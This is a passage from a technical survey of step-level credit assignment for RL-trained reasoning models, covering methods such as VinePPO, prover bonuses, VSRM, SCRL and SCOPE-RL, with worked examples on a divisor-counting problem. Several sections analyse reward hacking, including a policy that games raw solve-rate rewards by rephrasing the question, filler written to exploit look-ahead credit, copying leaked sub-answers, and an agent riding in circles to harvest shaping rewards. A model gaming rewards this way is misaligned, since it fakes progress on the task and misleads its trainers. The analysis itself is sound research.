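These results seem to contradict an argument by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) in *Rewarding Progress* that adding the policy's own step advantages to the outcome reward gives the policy the same updates as the outcome reward alone.

Write Q(s, a) for the solve rate after taking step a from state s, and V(s) for the solve rate before it. Training on outcomes pushes the policy, on average, in the direction

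E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ]

where ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes step a more likely. Now add α times the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The result is

(1 + α) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ] − α · V(s) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) ]

The last expectation is zero because the probabilities of all possible steps always sum to 1, so their changes cancel. This leaves the original direction multiplied by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

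For example, suppose the policy multiplies half the time and adds half the time at the last step of the 360 problem. Multiplying gets an outcome reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.5, while adding gets 0 and −0.5. With either measure, multiplying scores 1 more than adding, and only this difference affects the average update.

This argument is about averages with exact values, but real training uses a limited number of noisy samples. In the PPO runs that Kazemnejad and colleagues used for comparison, a token's advantage was the final result R minus the value network's prediction for the current state. As above, subtracting a number that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, even if the number is wrong. So the average updates of PPO and VinePPO point in the same direction, apart from technical details such as clipping. PPO's updates are noisier because it uses R, a single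 draw of 0 or 1, to estimate the solve rate after the step. If that rate is 0.5, the draw has a variance of 0.25, while the mean of nine completions has a variance of 0.028.

The effect of K supports this explanation. For the small model on MATH, accuracy was 19.9% with one completion per state, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. On GSM8K it was 50.1%, 51.9% and 53.4%. The estimates are unbiased for every K, so raising K only makes them less noisy. Noise may not explain everything, though, because with one completion per state VinePPO's credits are no less noisy than PPO's, yet it still beat PPO's 18.1% on MATH. One possible reason is that VinePPO leaves steps with an estimated credit of exactly zero out of the update, which avoids pointless changes to the policy.

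### Measuring progress with a different policy

To get more than a reduction in noise, Setlur and colleagues propose measuring progress with another policy, the prover. The policy in training writes the steps, but a step's bonus is the change in the prover's solve rate. The policy then learns from

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy, μ is the prover, and A^μ is the change in the prover's solve rate.

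This rule gives each step only its own bonus. If a step also got the bonuses of all later steps, the sum would telescope to the final result minus the prover's rate at the current state, and the prover would drop out of the average update. Because the rule leaves out later bonuses, the choice of prover matters, and a badly chosen prover can move the policy in the wrong direction.

A very strong prover is useless, because it can solve the problem from any state, even after a wrong step, so its solve rate never changes. A very weak one never succeeds and has the same problem. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy, assuming exact advantages:

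improvement ≥ c · η · ( E_s Var_a[A^μ(s, a)] + E_s E_a[A^μ(s, a) · A^π(s, a)] )

Here η is the learning rate, c is a positive constant, and the policy in training chooses the steps a. The first term is large if the prover's solve rate differs widely between the steps that the policy might take. The second is positive if the steps that raise the prover's solve rate also tend to raise the policy's, and negative if they tend to lower it. Neither term requires the prover to be better than the policy.

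A simple way to get a prover is to give the policy K attempts and require at least one to succeed, which is called "best-of-K" here. If the policy solves the problem with probability p, this prover solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the credit for three steps under different provers.

| Policy's solve rate before and after the step | Policy's own credit | Best-of-4 credit | Best-of-32 credit |
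|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0015 | 0 |

More tries help where the policy is weak, but they erase the signal where the policy is already strong. When Setlur and colleagues used such credits to guide a small model's search over solutions, best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

Running a prover at every step of training would take a lot of compute, so they trained a model to predict its solve rates from sampled completions, much as others do to label data for PRMs. They tested it on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. With the bonus, the 2B model scored about 7 points higher than it did when trained on outcomes alone, and it matched that run's accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 9B model gained about 6 points and needed a fifth of the samples to match its outcome-only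 run. In both cases the best prover was the 2B model before reinforcement learning, which was weaker than the policy it helped to train. With 16 or 32 samples, the trained 2B policy also solved some problems that the initial model had not solved with 256.

These savings apply only to the samples used in reinforcement learning. The predictor learned from more than 300,000 partial solutions with about 20 completions each, or roughly six million completions. The 2B training run had 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 rollouts. The method therefore saves sampling overall only if a developer can reuse the predictor many times.

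Setlur and colleagues also tried using raw solve rates as step rewards instead of differences between them. The policy hacked this reward, so training reward kept rising while test accuracy collapsed. With raw rates, a policy at a solve rate of 0.5 earns another 0.5 each time it writes a step that changes nothing. When the rates came from a strong prover, the policy ended up only rephrasing the question.

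### Rewarding progress to shorten reasoning

A step that changes nothing earns nothing, so the same differences can also teach a model to stop wasting steps. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called VSRM, which splits the reasoning at words such as "wait", "but" and "thus" because they often begin a new step.

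At each cut, VSRM adds the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. The share of correct answers therefore measures what the model can conclude from the text so far, whereas VinePPO measures what it could still work out. For rollout D, the share after step 2 would depend on whether the policy can combine 3, 2 and 2 without further reasoning. These completions also take much less compute, because they contain only an answer.

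The reward for a step is the change in this share, which is zero for most steps. Yue and colleagues found that these sparse rewards slowed learning, so they added another rule. If a step changes the share very little but a clear change follows within a few steps, the earlier step gets a discounted part of that change. With a discount of 0.5, a rise of 0.4 two steps later gives the current step a reward of 0.1. The rewards no longer telescope under this rule, because several steps are rewarded for the same rise. In principle, a policy could exploit this by writing filler just before a step that raises the share.

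VSRM made solutions much shorter. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average solution on AIME 2024 fell from 12,605 tokens to 7,065, while accuracy barely changed, from 28.8% to 29.2%. On 500 MATH problems, length fell from 4,960 tokens to 2,400 and accuracy from 82.4% to 82.2%. Ordinary PPO with the same number of updates only reduced the AIME solutions to 11,111 tokens, and VSRM without the look-ahead rule reduced them to 8,638. The results were slightly worse for DeepScaleR, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Its AIME solutions shrank from 8,515 tokens to 6,744, and its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 39.2%.

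### Sampling at fewer points

Two methods from 2026 also have the model finish the problem from an intermediate state, but at only one or two points per rollout.

The first, ProVer, is for agents that act over many turns, such as a program that shops on a simulated website. Sampling from every state takes extra work there, because the environment must also be restored for each completion. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use another language model, a judge, to choose where to sample. The judge compares a successful rollout with the failed ones from the same group and picks out a segment of up to four turns that may have led to the success. The policy then attempts the task eight times from the state before the segment and eight times from the state after it. If the success rate is higher from the later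 state, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in the segment. The judge's choice is never used as a reward, so a wrong choice mostly wastes samples.

Averaged over three environments, ProVer raised the success rate of a 2-billion-parameter model from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 64.4%. Giving GRPO the same number of additional rollouts did not help, with averages of 53.6% and 59.8%. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge with a random choice of segment, the 4B model did worse in all three environments. On question answering with a search tool, 19.5% of random segments showed an improvement, compared with 62.5% of those the judge picked. ProVer generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, and the judge required additional compute.

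Ignoring negative differences gives segments that have no effect a positive bonus on average, because only chance increases count. With eight completions on each side and a true success rate of 0.5, this bonus averages about 0.10. A good judge reduces the problem by rarely proposing such segments.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concentrating credit this way. In its tasks, success depended on a chain of five to eight steps, but the verifier checked only the final state. Concentrating credit on single turns did harm, while spreading it evenly over all turns of the same rollouts worked better. ProVer may avoid this problem because it keeps GRPO's advantage on every token and only adds to it.

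The second method, Double-Rollout, scores whole rollouts instead of individual steps. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut each rollout once, after 90% of its reasoning, and sample eight completions from that point. The average score of these completions replaces the rollout's reward. This roughly doubles the computation for rollouts, but the researchers think VinePPO would require too much computation to be practical for long reasoning.

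The single cut corrects for luck at the end of a solution. On hard problems, the completions of short, correct rollouts were right only 74% of the time on average, which suggests that many of the original answers were partly guesses. The correction can also raise the reward of a rollout with a wrong answer. Cutting rollout D just before the addition, for example, would raise its reward from 0 to 0.5. If a wrong rollout ends up with a positive advantage, the method trains on one of its correct completions instead, so that the policy does not learn the mistake.

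For Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 89.6% to 95.4%, compared with 91.5% under GRPO. Increasing GRPO's rollouts per problem from 16 to 128 took eight times as much compute per update and raised its accuracy to only 91.9%. For a Qwen3 model of the same size, the lead over GRPO on AIME 2026 was 1 point, and GRPO with 128 rollouts did better on one of two coding tests. These scores are all somewhat inflated because Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the same tests.

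The position of the cut matters more than the number of completions. Cutting at 50% or 75% of the reasoning gave only slightly worse results, but training with a cut at 25% or earlier made the model worse than it was at the start. A cut that early mostly measures how hard the problem is. At 99%, the text often already contains the answer, and most of the benefit disappears. Even two completions per rollout gave 94.6% on AIME 2026.

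### When no completion succeeds

Completions can provide a signal even when every rollout in a group failed, as they do for rollout D, but only if at least one rollout reached a state from which the policy sometimes succeeds. Suppose the solve rate is 0.01 at the start but 0.3 after an unusual first step. Eight ordinary rollouts will usually all fail. But if one of them contains the unusual step, nine completions from the state after it have a 96% chance of including at least one success, which would give the step credit.

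If the policy fails from every state it reaches, none of these methods gives a signal. VinePPO computes 0 − 0 for every step, and Best-of-K gives 1 − (1 − 0)^K = 0 for any number of tries. VSRM's answers are all wrong at every cut, Double-Rollout replaces one reward of 0 with an average of 0, and ProVer never starts because it needs a successful rollout to compare with the failed ones. The signal also vanishes when every completion succeeds, because each difference is then 1 − 1. *ForkGRPO* (2026), a related method for models that generate text by diffusion, checks for both cases by first drawing a few completions from each state. If they all get the same reward, it stops sampling for that problem.

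The signal can vanish even when the true rates are above zero. With a solve rate of 0.01 at each of three states, all 27 completions fail 76% of the time. Sampling more completions helps when the rates are this low, but not when the true rate is zero.

A separate prover is a partial exception, since it may succeed where the policy fails. If it solves the 360 problem 40% of the time after a correct factorisation and 10% after a false one, the difference distinguishes the two steps even for a policy that never reaches 12. But the prover must be strong enough to succeed sometimes and weak enough that the policy's mistakes lower its success rate. Another option is to score the content of each step. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a PRM to reward the correct opening steps of a failed solution, which provides a training signal even when every rollout is wrong. Unlike an exact check of the final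 answer, this reward depends on a trained model's judgment.

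## SCRL: turning a reference solution into a series of questions

Even when the policy fails from every state it reaches, it may find some of a reference solution's intermediate results if the prompt asks for them, so the solution can still provide a training signal. SCRL (Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, turns these results into milestone subproblems. The policy answers them in order in a single rollout, and each answer can earn its own reward. Unlike VinePPO, SCRL samples no extra completions, but it needs a reference solution for every training problem.

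### Writing the questions

Before training, a separate language model reads a problem, its final answer and its reference solution, and writes K questions of increasing difficulty. The last question is the original problem, and the others ask for intermediate results. Every answer must be a single numerical expression that a program can check. In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used K = 4 and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the questions.

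Three questions are enough for the 360 problem:

1. What is the prime factorisation of 360?
2. Write a divisor of 360 as 2^a·3^b·5^c. If it is a multiple of 6, how many values can a, b and c each take?
3. How many positive divisors of 360 are multiples of 6?

The answers are 2³·3²·5, then 3, 2 and 2, then 12. (Question 2 asks for three numbers, which SCRL's rules would not strictly allow.)

The prompt shows all the questions at once, as in a multi-part exam problem, and the policy writes its work on each one between numbered tags. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with training on hints. QuestA, one of the methods they compare to SCRL, first puts half of a known solution in the prompt and later only a quarter. Jiang and colleagues object that this trains the policy to continue from conclusions it never had to reach. SCRL is supposed to make the policy work out those conclusions itself.

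### From answers to credits

For each problem, SCRL samples half of the group from the prompt with all the questions and half from the original problem alone. Rollouts on the original problem get ordinary GRPO advantages, computed among themselves. SCRL includes them because the policy is tested only on original problems. The other rollouts, which Jiang and colleagues call curriculum rollouts, go through four steps.

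1. A program checks the K answers and records a reward of 1 or 0 for each, for example (1,1,0,1). A rollout that breaks the tag format gets 0 for everything.
2. SCRL keeps only the unbroken run of correct answers from the start, so (1,1,0,1) becomes (1,1,0,0). This is the prefix rule.
3. SCRL normalises the corrected rewards separately for each question. For rollout i and question j, A_i,j = (R_i,j − mean_j) / std_j, where the mean and standard deviation run over the curriculum rollouts' rewards on question j.
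4. Every token in rollout i's answer to question j gets A_i,j. Tokens outside the answers get zero, and so do all tokens of a rollout that breaks the format.

Suppose four curriculum rollouts on the 360 problem make the same mistakes as rollouts A to D.

| Rollout | Corrected rewards | Advantage on answer 1 | Advantage on answer 2 | Advantage on answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0,0) | −1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
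| B and C | (1,0,0) | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| D | (1,1,0) | +0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |

On question 1, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 · 0.25) ≈ 0.43, so a correct answer gets 0.25/0.43 ≈ 0.58. This is the population standard deviation, which Jiang and colleagues use in their proofs. The sample standard deviation, used in the earlier GRPO examples, would give 0.5 for a correct answer and −1.5 for an incorrect one.

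GRPO with step scores gave B and C no credit for factoring 360 correctly, because their later failures cancelled it. SCRL scores each answer on its own, so B and C get credit for the factorisation. But an answer also gets no credit for helping with a later one. If one way of writing out the factorisation makes the counting easier, SCRL's advantage on answer 1 does not reflect that.

No rollout solved question 3, so it produces no signal. The policy can still improve on the first two questions, and question 3 starts to produce a signal once some rollout gets all three right.

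The prefix rule is meant to stop the policy from earning rewards on later questions by guessing, without solving the earlier ones, but it can also penalise correct work. Suppose that, of four rollouts, one answers everything correctly, one misses only question 2, and two fail question 3, the final question. The corrected rewards on question 3 are then 1, 0, 0, 0, so the rollout that missed question 2 gets an advantage of −0.58 for a correct final answer. Rollouts on the original problem partly offset this because their rewards depend only on the final answer.

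A faulty question does more harm. If the stored answer to question 1 is wrong, a rollout that solves everything correctly earns nothing. But a policy with its own route to the answer does better than it would if a program searched its text for milestones. It can answer questions 1 and 2 because the prompt asks for them, then solve question 3 by counting the divisors of 60.

One drawback of splitting the group is that the rollouts on the original prompt are less likely to include both correct and incorrect answers. Jiang and colleagues used groups of eight, so only four rollouts per problem are on the original prompt. At a solve rate of 0.1, a group of eight is mixed 57% of the time and a group of four only 34%.

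### What the theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about the strength of the training signal. They measure it with the matrix

F(x) = (1/G) · Σ_i E[ A_i² · s_i s_iᵀ ], where s_i = ∇log π(o_i | x)

Here o_i is rollout i on problem x, and s_i is the change in the policy's parameters that makes this rollout more likely. For any direction in parameter space, F gives the average over rollouts of the squared component of s_i in that direction. The smallest eigenvalue of F, λ_min, is the strength of the signal in its weakest direction.

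The dead-zone theorem covers ordinary GRPO on a problem that the policy solves with a probability below δ:

λ_min(F) ≤ G · δ · (G − 1) · B²

where B is an upper limit on the length of s_i. Only mixed groups contribute to F, and the chance that a group of G rollouts contains any success is at most Gδ. The factor G − 1 comes from the largest squared advantage a single rollout can have.

The recovery theorem covers the prompt with K questions, for which F averages over the questions. It assumes that the corrected reward on each question before the last is 1 with a probability between p* and 1 − p*. Then

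λ_min(F) ≥ (1/K) · (1 − p*^G − (1 − p*)^G) · σ²

The middle factor is the lowest possible chance that a group is mixed on such a question. It is 68% for p* = 0.25 and the four curriculum rollouts that SCRL uses in practice. The constant σ² is a positive lower limit on the average squared size of s_i in every direction, for both correct and incorrect answers. This is a strong assumption for a network with billions of parameters, because many directions barely affect the output.

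Jiang and colleagues divide one bound by the other, conclude that the advantage over GRPO grows at least in proportion to 1/δ, and predict larger relative gains on harder problems. But the ratio grows only because GRPO's signal shrinks. Making a problem ten times harder to solve directly does not change the bound for the curriculum prompt.

SCRL depends almost entirely on the assumption that the earlier questions are moderately difficult. If the policy always gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, the rewards on every question are uniform, and SCRL learns as little from the curriculum rollouts as GRPO does from four failures. The prefix rule makes this condition harder to meet for later questions, because success rates can't rise along the sequence. If the policy gets each question right 60% of the time after solving the ones before it, its success rate on the third is only 22%.

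The proof of recovery uses only the first question, so the bound would hold even if that question were unrelated to the original problem, such as a multiplication that the policy gets right half the time. The theorem therefore guarantees that training receives a signal, but whether that signal helps with the original problem has to be tested experimentally.

### Results on very hard problems

Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,024 problems from a set of roughly 4,500 that Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had assembled in *InT*. Most problems in that set had been selected because 64 or 128 attempts produced no correct answer. At the start of training, more than 80% of rollout groups contained no success.

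Yang and colleagues' model instead compares a failed rollout with the reference solution, finds the first mistake and writes a single replacement step. On 334 of the problems, continuations succeeded 0.07% of the time from the mistake and 1.56% of the time from the replacement. So even a good step at the right place usually isn't enough. But more than 60% of the first mistakes came after the 50th step, which suggests that failed rollouts on such problems contain plenty of correct work to reward.

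Training with SCRL ran for 300 updates with 128 problems each, so each problem came up about 37 times. The table shows average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics benchmarks. The "best alternative" is the strongest of the four other methods compared: imitation of DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions, *DAPO*, QuestA, and NuRL (which adds abstract hints).

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best alternative | SCRL | Gain over GRPO |
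|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.7 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.4 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.1 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 1.9 |

SCRL has the best average for each model, but only the gain for the 4B model is large. For the Llama model, it beats the best alternative by 0.2 points. The 14B model also did better on tests outside mathematics with SCRL than with GRPO. Its accuracy was 41.4% instead of 36.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 89.0% instead of 84.2% on the HumanEval programming test.

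SCRL may also teach the policy to solve problems that were out of its reach, though the evidence is weaker for new problems than for the training problems. SCRL solved at least once a larger share of the training problems than GRPO did, even when Jiang and colleagues counted only SCRL's rollouts on the original prompt and an equal number of GRPO's. For new problems, the next table averages their results for the 4B model on the three hardest benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench), first with one attempt per problem and then with success in any of 64 attempts.

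| Training | One attempt | Any of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 40.5 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| GRPO | 9.8 | 36.8 |
| *DAPO* | 9.8 | 43.9 |
| SCRL | 13.5 | 41.4 |

GRPO made the model more accurate with one attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve with 64 attempts. SCRL avoided that loss and was far more accurate with one attempt, but with 64 it scored within a point of the untrained model and below both DAPO and plain imitation. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the table doesn't clearly show that SCRL enabled this model to solve unfamiliar problems it couldn't solve before.

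### Which part of the method helps

SCRL both adds questions to the prompt and rewards the answers separately. Jiang and colleagues tested these two parts on the 4B model, using five of the benchmarks. GRPO averaged 40.3%. A version that used SCRL's prompts and mixed groups, but checked only the last answer and gave the whole rollout a single advantage, averaged 43.9%. Full SCRL averaged 44.2%.

So 3.6 of the 3.9 points appeared without any step-level credit, and another pair of training runs could reverse the remaining 0.3. Rewarding every answer separately without the prefix rule gave 41.9%, which is worse than ignoring the intermediate answers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to rewarding later answers that follow earlier failures.

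The questions probably help because they show the policy what is worth computing. Someone who reads question 2 of the 360 problem no longer has to discover that counting exponents is the right approach. The policy then succeeds more often, more groups are mixed, and some of what it learns apparently carries over to the original prompt.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Lu, Kumar and colleagues took 98 hard problems that a model had failed in every attempt and added one simpler subproblem, with its worked solution, to each prompt. They checked that the additions did not give away the solutions to the original problems. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. This is more help than SCRL provides, since SCRL's policy has to write the solution to the simpler question itself.

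Jiang and colleagues also tested whether SCRL benefits merely from having more questions to train on.

| Training data | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 hard problems | GRPO | 40.3 | 1,161 |
| 4,096 hard problems | GRPO | 41.2 | 1,256 |
| SCRL's 4,096 questions, one per prompt | GRPO | 41.7 | 905 |
| 1,024 problems, four questions per prompt | SCRL | 44.2 | 1,752 |

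Quadrupling the number of questions improved GRPO by at most 1.4 points, compared with 3.9 for SCRL. The same 4,096 questions helped much more when the policy answered them together, which fits the idea that they mainly serve as context for one another. But SCRL's rollouts were about 50% longer than GRPO's on the same problems, and no control gave GRPO that much more text per update, so some of the difference could come from extra computation.

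The average rose with the number of questions per problem, from 41.8% at K = 2 to 42.8% at K = 3 and 44.2% at K = 4. The shorter versions kept only the last two or three questions of the full set, so they lost the easiest ones, and more rollouts made no progress at all. The comparison doesn't show whether the additional questions help as context or as sources of reward, because K changes both.

The questions do not have to be excellent. SCRL still averaged 43.0% when they were written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a far weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models were given the reference solution. Even with DeepSeek-V3.2's questions, the policy got all four answers right on fewer training problems than GRPO solved in their original form. The policy had to answer three more questions correctly, and some of them may have been harder or less clear than the problem they led up to.

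How much subproblems help depends on how many training problems the policy fails completely. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers from gpt-oss-120b to each of about 78,000 problems in common training sets. About 88% of the problems gave no signal, mostly because all eight answers were correct. The model failed all eight attempts on only 6.3% of the problems. Subproblems don't help when a problem is too easy, since the policy will usually get the subproblems right too.

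Raising the token limit is a simpler remedy for some of the failures. On a harder subset, the model produced no correct answer for 33.1% of the problems when it could write up to 16,000 tokens, and for 10.6% when it could write up to 64,000.

### Correct answers that the policy did not derive

SCRL checks only the answer to each question, so like an outcome reward, it can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues print one complete rollout, which contains a clear example. The problem is to count the directions in which a ball can leave a corner of an equilateral triangle, bounce off the sides, and first return to a corner after exactly 2,009 bounces. The solution comes down to counting pairs of whole numbers (a, b) that add up to 1,006 and have no common factor.

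In question 3, the task is to count how many of the 1,007 possible pairs have a common factor, and the correct answer is 505. One way to find it is to count the values of a from 0 to 1,006 that share a factor with 1,006 = 2 · 503. The rollout counts 504 multiples of 2, two multiples of 503 and one multiple of both, and computes 504 + 2 − 1 = 505. There are actually three multiples of 503 (0, 503 and 1,006) and two multiples of both (0 and 1,006). The two errors cancel, so the final number is correct and SCRL rewards everything in that answer, including the miscounts.

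Correct answers with flawed reasoning are not rare in outcome-based training. In one experiment in *FAPO* (2025), they stayed at around 30% of correct answers even as the model's accuracy improved. Shorter questions make errors less likely to cancel out, and the prefix rule prevents a lucky answer from counting after an earlier failure, but neither helps when the flaw is within a single answer.

A second weakness of the same example is that later questions reveal the answers to earlier ones. Question 1 asks for a formula for the number of bounces, and question 2 contains that formula, 2(a + b) − 3. Question 3 mentions "the 1007 pairs", which is the answer to question 2. Since the prompt shows all the questions at once, the policy could copy both answers. The rollout states the formula without deriving it, though this doesn't prove that the policy copied it.

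Copying would even have been safer here, because question 1 mistakenly places the end of the path at (5a, (5√3/2)b). If these are ordinary horizontal and vertical coordinates, the path crosses 2a + b − 3 sides, so a policy that worked this out carefully would get no reward for the whole rollout.

One example can't show how common these leaks are, but the instructions for writing the questions probably encourage them. Each question must make sense by itself and also build on the previous ones, and the easiest way to do both is to repeat the earlier result. Question 2 of the 360 example also leaks an answer, since the expression 2^a·3^b·5^c reveals which primes divide 360. If policies often copy leaked answers, they learn little from the rewards for intermediate answers, which may partly explain why separate credit added so little to SCRL.

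### SCOPE-RL: the prefix rule in a single reward

Two months later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, combined the same prefix rule with a simpler way of assigning credit. The policy again answers a series of sub-questions followed by the main problem, but the results go into a single reward for the whole rollout:

R = β · (1/m) · Σ_i Π_i + (1 − β) · Π_m · M

Here m is the number of sub-questions, not counting the main problem. Π_i is 1 if the first i sub-answers are all correct, M is 1 if the main answer is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. With the paper's setting of β = 0.5, the sub-questions are worth half the reward, and the main answer earns the other half only if every sub-answer is correct.

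On the 360 problem, with two sub-questions, rollout A gets 0, B and C get 0.25, D gets 0.5, and a perfect rollout would get 1. GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per rollout: −1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and +1.41 for D. The four attempts again give a signal, but it is cruder than SCRL's because B and C get no credit for factoring 360, and training reinforces D's mistaken addition as strongly as its correct factorisation. However, the reward works unchanged in any training algorithm that takes one number per rollout.

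SCOPE-RL also uses the sub-questions more selectively. The policy first makes eight attempts at the original problem. If at least half succeed, SCOPE-RL trains on all eight. Otherwise it discards them, samples eight new rollouts with the sub-questions in the prompt, and trains on those. Problems return to their original form as the policy gets better at them. Liu and colleagues point out that each update still uses eight rollouts per problem, as in GRPO, but a problem that needs sub-questions requires generating sixteen. The rule can also discard up to three correct solutions per group.

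The sub-questions differ from SCRL's in two ways. The model that writes them is given the final answer but no reference solution, so the method can be used on far more problems. The model also must not reveal any sub-answer in the prompt. The suggested wording for referring to an earlier result is "using the result of Sub-problem 1".

Without a reference solution, the stored sub-answers may be less reliable. Two annotators examined 200 sets of questions and found that every later question depended on an earlier one, but they were not asked whether the stored answers were right. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports that 21.6% of decompositions produced by heuristics failed. VERIFY-RL's own method works on calculus problems, where rules such as the chain rule can guarantee that a subproblem is easier and is part of the solution.

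Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems and tested it on mathematics and science questions. Its average accuracy was 55.8% with GRPO and 65.9% with the sub-questions. When they trained on a different set of problems, the sub-questions raised the average from 53.6% to 62.4%. A second stage of training, in which another language model grades the steps of correct solutions, raised the averages to 66.4% with the first set and 64.8% with the second. With the first set, this stage also shortened the solutions from 6,948 tokens to 5,815.

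These gains are larger than SCRL's, but they depend on the baseline. With GSPO, a better training algorithm than GRPO, sub-questions raised the score from 61.6% with outcome rewards alone to 66.0%, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.1. The gains also depend on the solve-rate threshold for using sub-questions. On the second set of training problems, raising this threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the average from 62.4% to 54.2%, barely above GRPO's.

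Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their reward much as Jiang and colleagues did, but got very different results. The models and benchmarks differ, so the numbers in this table are comparable only within a column.

| What earns a reward | SCRL (%) | SCOPE-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, no sub-questions (GRPO) | 40.3 | 55.8 |
| Final answer only, with sub-questions in the prompt | 43.9 | 57.6 |
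| Each answer separately | 41.9 | 60.2 |
| Each answer in the unbroken run from the start | 44.2 | 65.9 |

Providing the sub-questions as context accounts for 92% of the gain in SCRL but only 18% in SCOPE-RL. The leaks may explain part of this difference. When a prompt contains intermediate answers, it helps a lot as context, and rewarding the model for reproducing those answers adds little. When the prompt omits them, the context helps less and the model can learn more from the rewards.

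Difficulty may also matter, because SCRL's problems were so hard that almost any help with the final answer could be valuable. The two methods distribute credit differently too. In SCOPE-RL, a reward for a late answer reinforces the whole rollout, including the earlier work that answer depends on, so separate rewards may do less harm than in SCRL. No experiment so far has varied these factors one at a time. The SCOPE-RL benchmarks are small, with 392 different problems in total, but a gap of eight points between the first and last way of using sub-questions is hard to attribute to chance alone.

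In both columns, every version with sub-questions beats plain GRPO, and the prefix rule does best. It beats separate rewards by 2.3 points in SCRL and 5.7 in SCOPE-RL.

Experiments with agents also suggest that the value of separate rewards depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward for a multi-turn rollout among its subtasks before updating the policy. This method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, and 9.8 points higher on the navigation game FrozenLake. On two question-answering and research tasks, the difference was within noise. The gains were largest where the subtasks differed most from one another, and measurements taken during training had already indicated that the method would help little on the other two tasks.

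## Progressive point matching: partial credit that keeps the best solution best

When intermediate results earn rewards, a policy may earn more by collecting those rewards than by solving the problem. This difficulty arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer, which could earn more by repeatedly touching the ball than by scoring goals.

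### When the worse solver earns more

The same can happen on the 360 problem. Suppose a rollout earns 1 point for each of the reference solution's three results it contains: the factorisation 2³·3²·5, the counts 3, 2 and 2, and the answer 12. One policy follows the reference and always finds the first two results, but multiplies the counts correctly only 30% of the time. Another always counts the divisors of 60 instead. It never writes the first two results, but it reaches 12 in 90% of its attempts.

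| Policy | Solve rate | Average milestone reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 30% | 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 |
| Counts the divisors of 60 | 90% | 0 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

Training on this reward would favour the policy that fails most of the time. A larger reward for the final answer helps, but how large it must be depends on the policies. Here the answer must be worth more than 3.3 milestones to reverse the ranking. If the first policy solved the problem 85% of the time, the answer would have to be worth more than 40 milestones, and the milestones would then hardly matter.

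### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that never changes which policy is best. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. In one of their tasks, an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

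F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. For text it is usually 1, meaning no discount.

To see why this bonus is safe, add it up over a rollout with T steps:

Σ γᵗ · [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t from 0 to T − 1

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every rollout on the problem. If every final state has a potential of 0, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) also disappears, so the bonus changes every rollout's total by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this holds even if the potential is a poor guide to progress.

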